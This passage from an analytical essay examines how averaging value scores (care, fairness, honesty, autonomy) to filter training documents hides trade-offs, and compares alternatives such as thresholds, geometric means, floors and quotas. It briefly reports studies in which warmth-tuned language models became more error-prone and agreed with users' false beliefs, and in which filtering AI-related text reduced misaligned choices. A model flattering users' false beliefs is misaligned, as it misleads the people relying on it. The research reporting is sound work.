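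The effect doesn't require normal distributions. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (2016) proves a version for two yes-or-no variables. If both make selection more likely, and each has the same effect on the chance of selection whatever the value of the other, their association can't be stronger among the selected cases than in the population. A cut-off on a mean doesn't always meet the second condition, because a high score for care may get a document past the cut-off only if it also scores high for honesty.

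*Correcting for selection bias after conditioning on a sum score* (Boot, de Ron and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect in simulated data on nine symptoms of depression. A link here is an association between two symptoms among people who are alike on the others. In the model that generated the data, 29 of the 36 pairs of symptoms had a positive link and none had a negative one. When the analysis included only simulated people with at least five symptoms, the usual methods found negative links that did not exist. Larger samples didn't solve the problem, because the error came from the selection and not from chance. In interviews with real people, restricting the analysis to those with at least four symptoms gave fewer and weaker links, one of them negative.

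Filtering documents by their average score can change how many factors a researcher finds. In the corpus with correlations of 0.3, only one eigenvalue is above 1, so both Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis keep one factor. Among the documents that pass the filter, three eigenvalues are about 1.16 and the fourth is 0.53, so with many thousands of documents both methods would keep three factors. The average of the four values, which was the direction of largest variance before filtering, is now the direction of smallest variance. A researcher might conclude that the values are separate and somewhat opposed, when the filter caused the opposition.

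Research on intelligence tests has a related problem. *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* simulates test-takers and sorts them into groups by a selection variable. When that variable follows general ability more closely, the first component explains less of the variance in test scores within each group, because people in the same group have similar general ability.

In real data, too, a whole sample can look very different from its parts. *Participatory Development and Psychometric Evaluation of the Introspective Predictive Processing Inventory* describes a questionnaire for autistic and non-autistic adults. Parallel analysis found one factor in the combined sample, which explained 68% of the variance, but two factors within each group. Splitting the sample took out a large difference between people, which let smaller ones show. Selecting by score can do the same, but these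 groups were not selected by score, so this isn't Berkson's bias.

Both effects can occur together in a web corpus. Suppose the earlier example corpus, made up mostly of recipes and similar texts, has four values instead of two. Keeping the top tenth by mean then removes every recipe and the lower half of the other texts, and the correlation falls from 0.88 to −0.19. A strong correlation across the corpus therefore protects the developer only if it also holds among documents close to the cut-off.

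Earlier filters can also weaken the correlations between value scores. If educational value correlates at 0.4 with each of two value scores, keeping the most educational tenth of a corpus lowers a correlation of 0.3 between them to 0.19. Many public corpora have already been filtered in a similar way, so a researcher who finds weak correlations in one can't assume that they were weak on the open web.

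The best remedy is to count dimensions on a random sample taken before any filtering. If only the kept set is available, a researcher who knows the selection rule may be able to correct for it. Boot and colleagues do this for yes-or-no symptom data by calculating probabilities only over the combinations of symptoms that could have passed the cut-off. The correction worked well with large samples, but a high cut-off left less variation in the data and made weak links between symptoms hard to detect.

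*The Sum of All Fears* (2022) argues that selection by a sum score doesn't always introduce a bias, so sometimes no correction is needed. The correlation of −0.16 correctly describes the texts a model would train on. The mistake is to treat it as a description of the whole corpus, or as evidence that care and autonomy conflict. Values do sometimes conflict, but a researcher has to look for those conflicts in unfiltered text.

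### Documents that no weights can single out

Adjusting the weights may not keep out all lopsided documents. More weight on autonomy would push the guide for the family below the leaflet, but other lopsided texts, such as a considerate and respectful article full of false claims, may still score well.

Suppose a leaflet scores 3.9 on all four values, while four lopsided documents each score 5 on three values and 1 on the fourth, each scoring low on a different value. The lopsided documents average 4 on every value, so their composite scores also average 4 whatever the weights, and at least one must be 4 or more. The leaflet's composite is always 3.9, so any cut-off that keeps it also keeps at least one lopsided document.

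In the theory of decisions with several goals, one option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The options that no other option dominates form the Pareto front. All five documents in the example are on the front, but the leaflet does not come first under any set of weights.

*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, explains the general result with two goals. Any point on the front can come first under some choice of weights if the front bulges outwards. If it curves inwards, only the extreme points at its ends can come first, never the balanced options between them. *A Framework for Controllable Pareto Front Learning with Completed Scalarization Functions* (2023) credits the result to work by Das and Dennis in 1997 and to a textbook by Boyd and Vandenberghe.

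The limit doesn't always matter in practice. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared weighted sums with a search method that doesn't have this limit, in an experiment on reducing bias in a model's predictions. The two methods produced similar-looking fronts, although covering the front with weighted sums required more combinations of weights.

In a corpus of hundreds of millions of texts, some documents probably score 5 on everything and dominate all the rest, so the front matters little. But a developer who needs a large training set has to accept many documents below the front, and the argument about the leaflet also applies there, because it requires only that the leaflet score lower on every value than the four lopsided documents do on average. A developer who wants the leaflet without the other four needs a rule that isn't a weighted sum.

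### When the mean does well

Strong correlations between the scores are the most obvious reason to use their mean. When four normally distributed scores correlate with one another at 0.8, only about one in 5,000 documents in the top tenth by mean score is below the corpus average on a given value.

Averaging also reduces noise. Suppose that all four scores measure the same quality, and half of each score's variance is random error. If we keep the top tenth of documents by one score, their true quality averages 1.24 standard deviations above the overall mean. If we keep the top tenth by the mean of the four scores, it averages 1.57 above, because the errors partly cancel. Separate scores can also mislead, because a document's lowest score is often low due to random error. For example, if a document deserves a 4 on every value and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.7,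 its lowest score will be about 3.3 on average.

The developer must also be willing to let high scores on some values make up for low scores on others. Averaging is a poor rule for a value that must not fail, since some documents that fail on it will still pass if their other scores are high enough.

Even when these conditions hold, a higher average score doesn't guarantee better training data. If a document's usefulness were a weighted sum of its ratings, and the ratings had similar spreads and correlations, selecting by the equal average would work better than selecting by the typical single rating, as long as single ratings improved on random selection overall. Zhuang and colleagues found the opposite for their four new ratings, so something other than the level of the scores probably affected their result. The calculations above predict what the kept set will contain, but not how a model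 trained on it will behave.

### A rubric with five correlated criteria

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) provides a real example of correlated scores and an accept decision. Three AI agents each wrote reports for 70 consulting tasks, and former management consultants scored each of the 210 reports from 0 to 3 on five criteria: accuracy of data, rigour of analysis, relevance, precision in carrying out calculations and other instructions, and format.

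The correlations between criteria ranged from 0.45 to 0.74, with a mean of about 0.60. The first component accounts for about 68% of the variance and the second eigenvalue is only about 0.67, so Kaiser's rule would keep one factor. The researchers suspect two or three, and the correlations give some support for more than one. If there were a single factor, splitting four criteria into two pairs and multiplying the pairs' correlations would give the same product for every split. Pairing data accuracy with precision (0.74) and relevance with format (0.66) gives 0.49, but pairing data accuracy with format and precision with relevance gives only 0.25. The quality of the reports' content and the quality of their presentation seem to vary partly separately.

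To be accepted, a report needed a mean score of at least 2.5, no score of zero, and a pass on at least 80% of the task's yes-or-no checks. Of the 59 reports that passed enough checks, 42 scored 2 or more on every criterion, and 29 of those were accepted. Another 12 scored below 2 on exactly one criterion, which was precision in five cases, data accuracy in four and format in three.

Asthana and colleagues count all 12 as reports that a single criterion kept from acceptance, which is probably too many. Thirteen reports with no score below 2 still missed the required mean, so some of the 12 might have missed it even without their weakest criterion.

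Neither rigour nor relevance was ever the only criterion with a low score. The researchers argue that both still contribute, because they correlate with acceptance at 0.47 and 0.34. This is weaker evidence, since an exact copy of another criterion would also correlate with acceptance. But both count towards the mean, so they can decide a close case.

The rule against zeros rejected no report that the other two conditions would have accepted. The researchers keep it as a safeguard for future data, but it can never change the outcome, because even a report with one zero and four 3s has a mean of 2.4, which is too low. The rule could make a difference if the required mean were lower.

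The study also shows how much compensation can depend on which model wrote the text. The researchers calculated a score out of 100 from the ratings and the checks, once in the ordinary way and once with the whole score set to zero if any criterion got a zero. The stricter version lowered the average from 50.2 to 38.5 for Claude Opus 4.6, but by less than 0.1 for OpenAI's o3-deep-research. All seven of o3's reports with a zero had zeros on all five criteria, so there was almost nothing to cancel. Claude had 29 reports with a zero, but they averaged only about two zeros each, and their other criteria still counted toward the ordinary score.

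Reports that fail on everything raise the correlations between criteria, as recipes do in a web corpus, so the criteria were probably less correlated among the better reports. A single expert graded each report, so a halo effect, in which the grader's overall impression influences every score, may have raised the correlations further. The criteria measure professional quality rather than moral values, and a careless calculation in a consulting report is a very different flaw from a manipulative passage on a web page.

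Still, the scores in this study are clearly correlated but not redundant. Of the 17 reports that passed enough checks but scored below 2 on at least one criterion, 12 did so on only one of the five.

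## Trade-offs between values that an average hides

When a text scores high on three values and low on the fourth, whatever raised one of the high scores may also have lowered the fourth. A doctor who writes gently to a dying patient may soften the prognosis, which makes her letter kinder but less honest. If no rewording could make the letter more honest without making it less kind, the two values conflict, and the letter is already on the Pareto front of the letters she could have written.

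Two values trade off across documents when texts in a corpus that score high on one tend to score low on the other, which appears as a negative correlation. Values can also conflict within a text, where the writer has to give up some of one to get more of the other, and this need not produce a negative correlation. Suppose care and honesty correlate at 0.7 because spam is bad at both and edited text is good at both. Everyone who writes a letter about a prognosis could still have to choose between them, but such letters are too rare to change the correlation much. A negative correlation can also arise without any conflict. In a corpus of sentimental verse and repair manuals, the kinder texts might be less accurate, although a manual could easily be kinder without losing accuracy.

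*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that helpfulness and honesty correlate at 0.715 in its data on chatbot replies, yet disagree in 24.2% of samples. We would expect about that much disagreement from the correlation alone. If two normally distributed scores correlate at r, they rank two random texts in opposite orders with probability arccos(r)/π, which is 24.6% at a correlation of 0.715, 20% at 0.8 and 40% at 0.3. So scores for even strongly correlated values often rank two texts in opposite orders, whether or not either text contains a conflict between those values.

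### Four documents

The scores below are illustrative, and no rater produced them.

- **A consoling page.** A charity tells people whose relatives died of sepsis that nothing they did could have changed the outcome. For some of them, calling an ambulance sooner would have.
- **Pushy health advice.** A clinic's article on blood pressure is warm and accurate, and lists the side effects of the tablets. It also tells readers that the decision isn't theirs to make and that anyone who refuses treatment is failing their children.
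- **A blunt report of misconduct.** An inspector names a nursing-home manager who falsified medication records, sets out the evidence and his reply, and spares the residents' families no detail.
- **An even-handed account of a harsh policy.** A newspaper explains a rule that stops benefits for people who miss an appointment. It gives supporters and critics equal space and mentions in one line that some claimants went hungry.

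| Document | Care | Fairness | Honesty | Autonomy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consoling page | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Health advice | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3.75 |
| Misconduct report | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3.75 |
| Policy account | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.25 |

A cut-off of 4 on the mean keeps the consoling page and the policy account and drops the inspector's report and the health advice. The least honest of the four texts passes because its other scores raise its mean. The inspector's report and the health advice have the same mean, so a developer who lowers the cut-off to admit one also admits the other.

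Only some of these low scores reflect a conflict between values. The clinic could give the same facts just as warmly and leave the decision to the reader. If pressure does persuade more people to take tablets they need, though, care for their health would conflict with their autonomy. The newspaper could describe the hungry claimants in more detail without being unfair to the policy's supporters, since their hunger is a fact about the policy. The charity does face a conflict, because although it can truthfully say that doctors also miss sepsis, no honest wording will comfort someone who waited too long the way the false sentence does.

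The report's low care score may come from the rubric. The inspector presumably wrote the report because residents were at risk. A rater who judges tone gives it a 2, while one who considers the residents might give it a 4, which would raise the mean to 4.25, enough to keep the report. A rubric for care should therefore specify whose wellbeing counts and tell raters not to mistake a soft tone for concern.

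Even accurate scores for each value may leave out how those values conflict. In Reblitz-Richardson's tests, the directions for two moral foundations explained little of how a model represented a dilemma between them.

### Warmer models that make more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, measured a problem close to the charity's. They took 3,667 exchanges between people and chatbots and rewrote each reply in a warmer style, keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and tested the models on medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

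The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tasks, and the warm models' rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. When the user expressed sadness, the gap was 11.9 points. The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief.

Fine-tuning in general doesn't seem to be the cause. The researchers trained two of the models on cold, terse versions of the same replies, and the resulting models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also scored about as well as before on tests of mathematics and, with one exception, general knowledge.

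This result is a problem for document scoring because the rewritten replies were meant to keep the content of the originals. A rater might have given them a 5 for care and the same honesty score as before, so the developer would have seen no sign in the training texts of the conflict that later appeared in the trained model.

But a wrong answer isn't always dishonest, and warmth is a writing style, which is narrower than care. Fine-tuning on a few thousand uniformly warm replies is also much more concentrated than pretraining on a varied corpus. Still, the experiment is a good reason to test a model for honesty after selecting its training documents for care.

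### A single reward for several values

Developers often train chatbots on preference data, pairs of replies to the same prompt with the better one labeled. When the labels cover several values, many methods combine them into a single reward, and the model learns to produce replies with a higher reward.

Shen and colleagues tried this with three values: helpfulness, honesty (admitting uncertainty) and truthfulness (getting facts right). They weighted the three equally in a single reward and used it to train an eight-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. They also tested methods that learn directly from the pairs. The last column is the mean of the other three.

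| Training | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Reinforcement learning on one equal-weight reward | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Learning from pairs, with weighted values | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Learning from pairs, with a separate output layer for each value | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Reinforcement learning raised the mean slightly but lowered honesty and truthfulness. A developer who looked only at the mean would have called this an improvement. The other two methods raised all three values, so the losses were avoidable. One of those methods also used fixed weights, which suggests that the training algorithm partly caused the losses.

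The researchers then built a harder set of 7,500 pairs in which the more helpful reply was the less honest one. Some labels favoured the helpful reply and others the honest one. An ordinary model trained on all the labels together fell to 0.34 on helpfulness and 0.07 on honesty. The weighted method, which took account of the value each label was about, reached 0.61 and 0.34 on the same pairs. Conflicting examples seem to do the most damage when a method ignores which value each one serves.

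Helpfulness and honesty conflicted in one of their examples, a prompt that asked what Real Madrid's president thought about Ronaldo's contract. The part of the model trained for helpfulness speculated about the player's future, while the part trained for honesty kept to what the source passage supported. The two values agreed on another prompt, which asked for a script to find credit card numbers in files. The honest version avoided a factual mistake and was also safer, because it recorded only each file's location and didn't print the numbers on the screen.

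Helpfulness and harmlessness are the best-known pair of competing values in chatbot training. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports both the average reward and the reward on whichever value does worst, and the two can rank training methods differently. When annotators labeled randomly chosen comparisons, a small Llama model reached an average of 8.27 and a worst-value reward of 3.79. With APO, an existing method that chooses comparisons by how uncertain their labels are, the average fell to 7.87 but the worst-value reward rose to 5.30. Someone who saw only the average would reject APO, even though it did better on the weaker value.

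Some teams avoid conflicts by training only on pairs where the values agree. Vu and colleagues argue that this discards useful information. Their method keeps conflicting pairs and decides, for each pair and each value, whether a label is worth collecting. With the same number of labels, it reached 8.71 on average and 7.66 on the worst value. On datasets with four or five values, though, the methods differed by little more than chance variation.

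An overall verdict can hide more than an average does, because nobody knows its weights. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected 26,804 choices by clinicians between pairs of answers to medical questions, along with separate ratings for harmlessness and accuracy. The clinicians' favourite model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. Llama 3.3 70B, the second least preferred, failed in 6.8%. Across the 12 models in the paper's main table, preference rank and harmlessness failures correlate at only about 0.1. (The paper's chart gives −0.61, which the table doesn't reproduce.)

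The models weren't all tested on the same cases, and the cases for models that could read images included some very hard ones, so the failure rates aren't a fair ranking. The clinicians' choices may also reflect presentation, since length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of their preferences than harmlessness and accuracy did.

### How replies differ from web documents

A chatbot has to give one reply, so if two values conflict, its developer must decide which takes priority. Someone selecting documents for a corpus can keep both a consoling page and an inspector's report, and the new model will learn from both. They still have to decide how many texts of each kind to include.

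The two replies in a pair also answer the same question, which removes most differences in topic and type of text. Correlations between values in preference data may therefore differ greatly from those across the web. A reply has a known reader, whose request often creates the conflict between values, whereas the charity's page has many readers. Its false sentence comforts some of them and misleads others who want to know what to do next time.

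Pretraining also differs because it trains a model to predict a document, not to treat it as an example of a good answer. A page that quotes a bully and then condemns him may teach the model about bullying without making it more likely to bully. So although the experiments with preference data show that a single score can hide a loss, their figures don't carry over to document selection.

### What harm filters remove

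Document selection can also harm a value without any document scoring badly on it. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026), a benchmark published by the AI association AAAI, tested whether filters for harmful content make some groups of people rarer in the training data.

They surveyed 55 technical reports on language models to find out which filters developers use, then reproduced seven. They tested these filters on five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Software found the names of people in these pages and matched them to a database of 10.8 million people that records gender and origin. Each sample had about 128,000 such mentions. "Post-colonial" in the table includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

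| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
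| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Each percentage is the share of a group's mentions that a filter removed. Each of the five harm filters removed the largest share from one of the two groups of women. FastText removed mentions of Western women at three times the rate for Western men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically worsen the under-representation of women.

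The harm filters consistently lower women's share of the mentions, but the effect on the corpus is small. Women account for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the Shutterstock list, the most aggressive of these filters. Some of the loss comes from pornography, since the occupation removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. The last two filters in the table, which keep pages that resemble a high-quality source, raised women's share, to 24.7% with the OpenWebText filter.

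Those two quality filters could not replace a harm filter, because they kept a larger share of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged than of sentences overall. The Wikipedia version kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of the flagged ones (the paper's text says 93.5%), while the OpenWebText version kept 55% and 69.3%. This is a trade-off between quality and harmlessness across documents, but the flags are crude. The most common matches on the word lists included "sex", "slave" and "married to", any of which could appear in a good encyclopedia.

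The harm filters also differed in which sentences they flagged. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged. A single "harm" score from either filter would have hidden the choice of what to count as harmful.

A fairness score for each document can't detect this kind of under-representation, because no page is unfair merely for mentioning a man. Developers have to count who appears in the corpus before and after filtering. The benchmark's count covers only named people with entries in public databases. It also doesn't show how the missing mentions would affect a model, because the researchers didn't train one.

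Filtering can also reduce what a model knows. Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned choices by removing text about AI, but they don't expect to recommend doing so. In a discussion of the results, one of them predicted that models trained this way would understand AI risk much less well, which might make them worse at helping with safety research and at advising policymakers and the public. The team hasn't measured this loss, and it prefers to add texts about well-behaved AI.

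### Conflicts in written specifications

Even a better rubric may leave some conflicts unsettled, as model specifications do. These are long documents in which AI companies set out how a model should behave. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that when principles in these documents conflict or leave gaps, much is left to the discretion of annotators and to the training algorithm.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a manager wants a paragraph, with no caveats, promising the board that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

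Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). The researchers used these scales to classify the models' answers. Out of more than 300,000 scenarios, over 70,000 produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

Disagreement among models was a good sign of problems in the specification they were meant to follow. Three models judged whether answers from five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published specification. A majority of the judges found that all five answers broke it in 9.7% of the scenarios where the five models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. If five very different answers all break the rules, the rules may be impossible to follow. For example, refusing a request for risky information could violate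 the instruction to assume good intentions, while answering could violate a safety rule.

The judges often disagreed too. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The judge o3 approved because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out two established theories sacrificed accuracy. Two document raters could similarly disagree about a web page that misleads by omission, one giving it a 4 for honesty and the other a 2.

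The twelve models also had different priorities. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini to favour emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok to favour efficiency. These tendencies appeared when the models answered requests, and the models might differ less when rating documents. But if a rubric asks for one overall score and doesn't explain how to handle conflicts between values, the choice of rater may decide which value gets priority.

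The scenarios were written to be difficult, so the percentages don't measure how common conflicts are in ordinary use, let alone on the web. But they show that a specification far longer than a typical rubric can leave many conflicts unresolved.

### Whose weights

People who agree on every score can still disagree about which documents to keep, because they weight the values differently. A hospice nurse might count care double, and an investigative journalist might count honesty double. The table applies their weights to the four documents, using 0.4 for the doubled value and 0.2 for each of the others. Bold marks the documents that pass a cut-off of 4.

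| Document | Equal weights | Care double | Honesty double | Autonomy double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consoling page | **4.00** | **4.20** | 3.60 | **4.00** |
| Health advice | 3.75 | **4.00** | **4.00** | 3.20 |
| Misconduct report | 3.75 | 3.40 | **4.00** | 3.80 |
| Policy account | **4.25** | 3.80 | **4.40** | **4.40** |

The nurse keeps the consoling page and drops the report, while the journalist does the opposite. Equal weights are not neutral between them, because they lead to the nurse's decision on both of these documents but to the opposite of her decision on the policy account.

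The *CoVal* dataset (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much people disagree about such priorities. About 1,000 people in 19 countries rated criteria for how a chatbot should respond to value-laden requests, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

The criteria often contradict each other. When the topic was whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, some criteria called for arguments on both sides and others for a clear stance. One criterion for responses about polygyny in rural Senegal was to leave out religious commentary, and another was to explain the Islamic context.

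The researchers released the full set of criteria and a core set with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. The core set is easier to use, but they warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants. Because the process removes contradictions, it can't keep both of two opposing views on a prompt.

To score a reply against the full set, they multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, then add the results for the criteria that the reply meets. A criterion with 16 raters therefore counts twice as much as one with a single rater and the same average. Averaging over people can hide a conflict, just as averaging over values does. If half of the raters give a criterion 8 and half give it −8, its average is 0 and it adds nothing to the score, like a criterion that nobody cares about.

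In a follow-up with 982 people and 140 prompts, individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time. The scores ordered replies the same way as the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. They thus predicted the group's compromise better than they predicted its members' choices. Hitzig and colleagues write that when preferences are split, "any single aggregated score necessarily encodes a particular compromise".

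Defenders of a fixed weight can reply that every other selection rule also involves a choice between values. Rejecting any text with a score of 2 or less would drop all four documents, which favours people who would rather lose an honest report than keep an unkind one. Choosing documents at random keeps whatever balance of values the web has. Asking a crowd leaves the decision to whoever recruits the crowd and combines its answers.

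The reply is correct, but some rules are still better than others, because some weights are easier to defend and some choices are easier to inspect and reverse. If a developer publishes all four scores, the journalist can apply her own weights and find the inspector's report among the rejected documents, which she couldn't do with only the mean.

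## Selection rules that keep the dimensions separate

A developer who has four scores for every document can decide what to keep without averaging them. The table shows the results of applying the mean and six other rules to the guide that overrules the elderly mother (5, 5, 5, 1) and the leaflet that scores 4 on everything. The cut-offs are examples, and s₁ to s₄ are the scores for care, fairness, honesty and autonomy.

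| Rule | Keep a document if | Guide | Leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)/4 ≥ 4 | 4.00, kept | 4.00, kept |
| Threshold on every value | s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ are all ≥ 3 | Rejected | Kept |
| Minimum | the lowest of the four scores ≥ 3 | 1, rejected | 4, kept |
| Geometric mean | (s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄)^(1/4) ≥ 4 | 3.34, rejected | 4.00, kept |
| Mean with a floor | mean ≥ 4 and no score below 2 | Rejected | Kept |
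| Quota for each value | at least one score is among the corpus's highest for that value | Kept | Rejected |
| Distance to a target of 5, 5, 5, 5 | √[(s₁ − 5)² + … + (s₄ − 5)²] ≤ 3 | 4.00, rejected | 2.00, kept |

### Thresholds and minimums

With a threshold on every value, a 5 for care can't make up for a 1 for autonomy. Thresholds can also differ between values. If a developer requires at least 2 on care and at least 3 on the other three, the inspector's report and the account of the benefits policy pass, while the consoling page and the pushy health advice fail. None of the four sets of weights tried on those documents gave that result.

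Thresholds work badly for documents near the cutoff. If a document must score at least 3 on each of the four values, a dull text that scores 3 on all of them passes, but an outstanding one with 5, 5, 5 and 2 fails.

Requiring a document's lowest score to be at least 3 keeps the same documents as requiring at least 3 on every dimension. A developer can also rank documents by their lowest score and select the best tenth. But this ranking doesn't take the other scores into account, so a text with 5, 5, 5 and 2 ties with one that scores 2 throughout. On a five-point scale with whole numbers, the lowest score can take only five values, and the developer will need something else, such as the mean, to break the ties.

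### What thresholds cost

Each added threshold removes more documents. Half of a corpus scores above average on any one value if the scores are normally distributed. The share that scores above average on all four depends on how strongly they correlate:

| Correlation between every pair of values | Share above average on all four |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% |
| 0.3 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 31% |

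With eight independent values instead of four, only 0.4% of documents would pass. A developer who has a long rubric and needs trillions of tokens would have to set the thresholds very low.

Random error can make good documents fail. If a document deserves a 4 on every value and the rater's errors have a standard deviation of 0.7, the document has an 8% chance of scoring below 3 on any given value. It has a 27% chance of failing at least one of four such thresholds, and a 62% chance with twelve. Its mean over four values would fall below 3 only about 0.2% of the time, because the errors partly cancel.

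Scoring every document twice and averaging the two runs would cut the loss from 27% to 8% if the errors in the two runs are independent. Rescoring only the documents that narrowly fail would take less computation, but it would also give bad documents a second chance to pass.

Neutral documents are a bigger problem. If the scale runs from "absent" to "strongly present", a cake recipe gets the lowest score for fairness and is rejected. If four in five documents are similarly neutral, thresholds discard 80% of the corpus, including most of its practical information, even though raters found nothing wrong with it. A signed scale from −2 to 2 avoids this. The guide would score 2, 2, 2 and −2, the leaflet all 1s and the recipe all 0s, so a threshold just below 0 would reject only the guide. If raters can answer "not applicable", the developer can instead apply each threshold only to documents where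 the value applies.

### The geometric mean

The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four scores. It equals the ordinary mean when all the scores are the same and is lower when they differ. The guide gets 3.34 and the leaflet gets 4.

High scores still compensate for low ones, but less and less as the low score falls. Raising the guide's autonomy score from 1 to 2 would lift its geometric mean from 3.34 to 3.98, whereas raising the leaflet's from 4 to 5 would lift it only from 4 to 4.23. The geometric mean therefore suits a developer who minds coercion much more than mild pushiness. A cut-off of 4 rejects every document with a score of 2 or less, since even three 5s and a 2 give only 3.98. Three 5s and a 3 give 4.40 and pass.

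The result depends on where the scale starts. If the developer relabels the same five grades 0 to 4, the guide's geometric mean drops to 0 and the leaflet's to 3. Any document with even one bottom grade, including every recipe, now gets 0, however good the rest of it is. Signed scales don't work, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one. A text with 2, 2, −2 and −2 would get the highest possible result.

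The Human Development Index is the best-known composite index that limits compensation in this way. The United Nations Development Programme calculates it for countries from measures of health, education and income, and switched from an ordinary mean to a geometric mean in 2010. A country with 0.9 for health, 0.9 for education and 0.3 for income now gets 0.62, while a country with 0.7 on all three gets 0.70. Under an ordinary mean, both would get 0.70. The index also needs a zero point for each measure, which for health is a life expectancy of 20 years. A rubric for documents has no such natural limit, so its zero point would be more arbitrary.

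### How the Flourishing AI Benchmark combines its dimensions

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) uses geometric means to combine scores for values closer to those in a document rubric. Its Flourishing AI Benchmark tests how well chatbots support seven parts of a good life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Each of these dimensions has three component scores from 0 to 100. The first is the share of factual questions answered correctly. For the second, language models judge the chatbot's free-text advice on the dimension. For the third, they judge its advice on other dimensions wherever it touches on this one. The dimension's score is the geometric mean of these three, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores.

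The researchers chose this method so that strength in one area could not hide weakness in another. It made little difference to the top models. OpenAI's o3 came first with 72 overall, despite scoring only 43 for faith. An ordinary mean of its seven scores would have been 73.4, and ranking by ordinary means would have left the top three models in the same order. All 28 models did badly on faith, so the penalty was similar for all of them.

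The geometric mean had a larger effect within the dimensions. GPT-4o mini's component scores for character were 6, 85 and 82, which gave it 34 for the dimension instead of the 58 an ordinary mean would have given. The 6 is its percentage of correct answers on a four-option multiple-choice test of moral scenarios, where guessing would give about 25. A score that far below chance may reflect trouble with the test's format. Rules that limit compensation give the most influence to the lowest score, so they also magnify the effect of a faulty low score.

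The benchmark has a stricter rule for individual pieces of advice. Judges answer yes-or-no questions about each one, which can earn it at most 32.5 points. Advice that promotes harmful behaviour loses 100 points, and the researchers raise all negative totals to 0, so no amount of good advice can outweigh the harm. But they then take an ordinary mean over all the model's answers. If a model gave one harmful answer in 50, the component would fall by at most two points. A useless answer also gets 0, so the component can't distinguish a model that sometimes does harm from one that sometimes fails to help.

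*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) keeps the geometric mean in a version of the benchmark with Christian criteria. It says that strong performance in one dimension "cannot compensate for weakness in another". That is too strong, because a model with 50 on one dimension and 80 on the other six gets 75 overall, and if the six rise to 90 while the weak one stays at 50, it gets 83.

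### Floors and quotas

A selection rule can rank documents by their mean score and also reject any document with a score below a set floor. The floor must be higher than the lowest score the mean already allows, or it will never reject anything. The rule against zeros that Asthana and colleagues used for consulting reports had no effect for this reason.

A low floor removes few of the documents that would otherwise be kept. In the earlier calculation for the top tenth by mean, with correlations of 0.3, a floor one standard deviation below average on every value would remove less than 1% of the kept documents, while a floor at the average would remove about a fifth. A low floor also rarely rejects good documents because of rating errors. With the rater whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.7, a text that deserves 4 on all four values has less than a 1% chance of scoring below 2 on any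 of them.

A floor works only if the low score is accurate, and a halo effect could raise the guide's low score enough to pass a floor of 2. A floor also doesn't exclude documents that barely meet it, so a text with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 2 still passes.

Selection by mean also loses many of the best documents for any single value. A developer can solve this problem with quotas, which reserve part of the kept set for each value. If the four values are independent, taking the top 2.6% on each keeps a tenth of the corpus.

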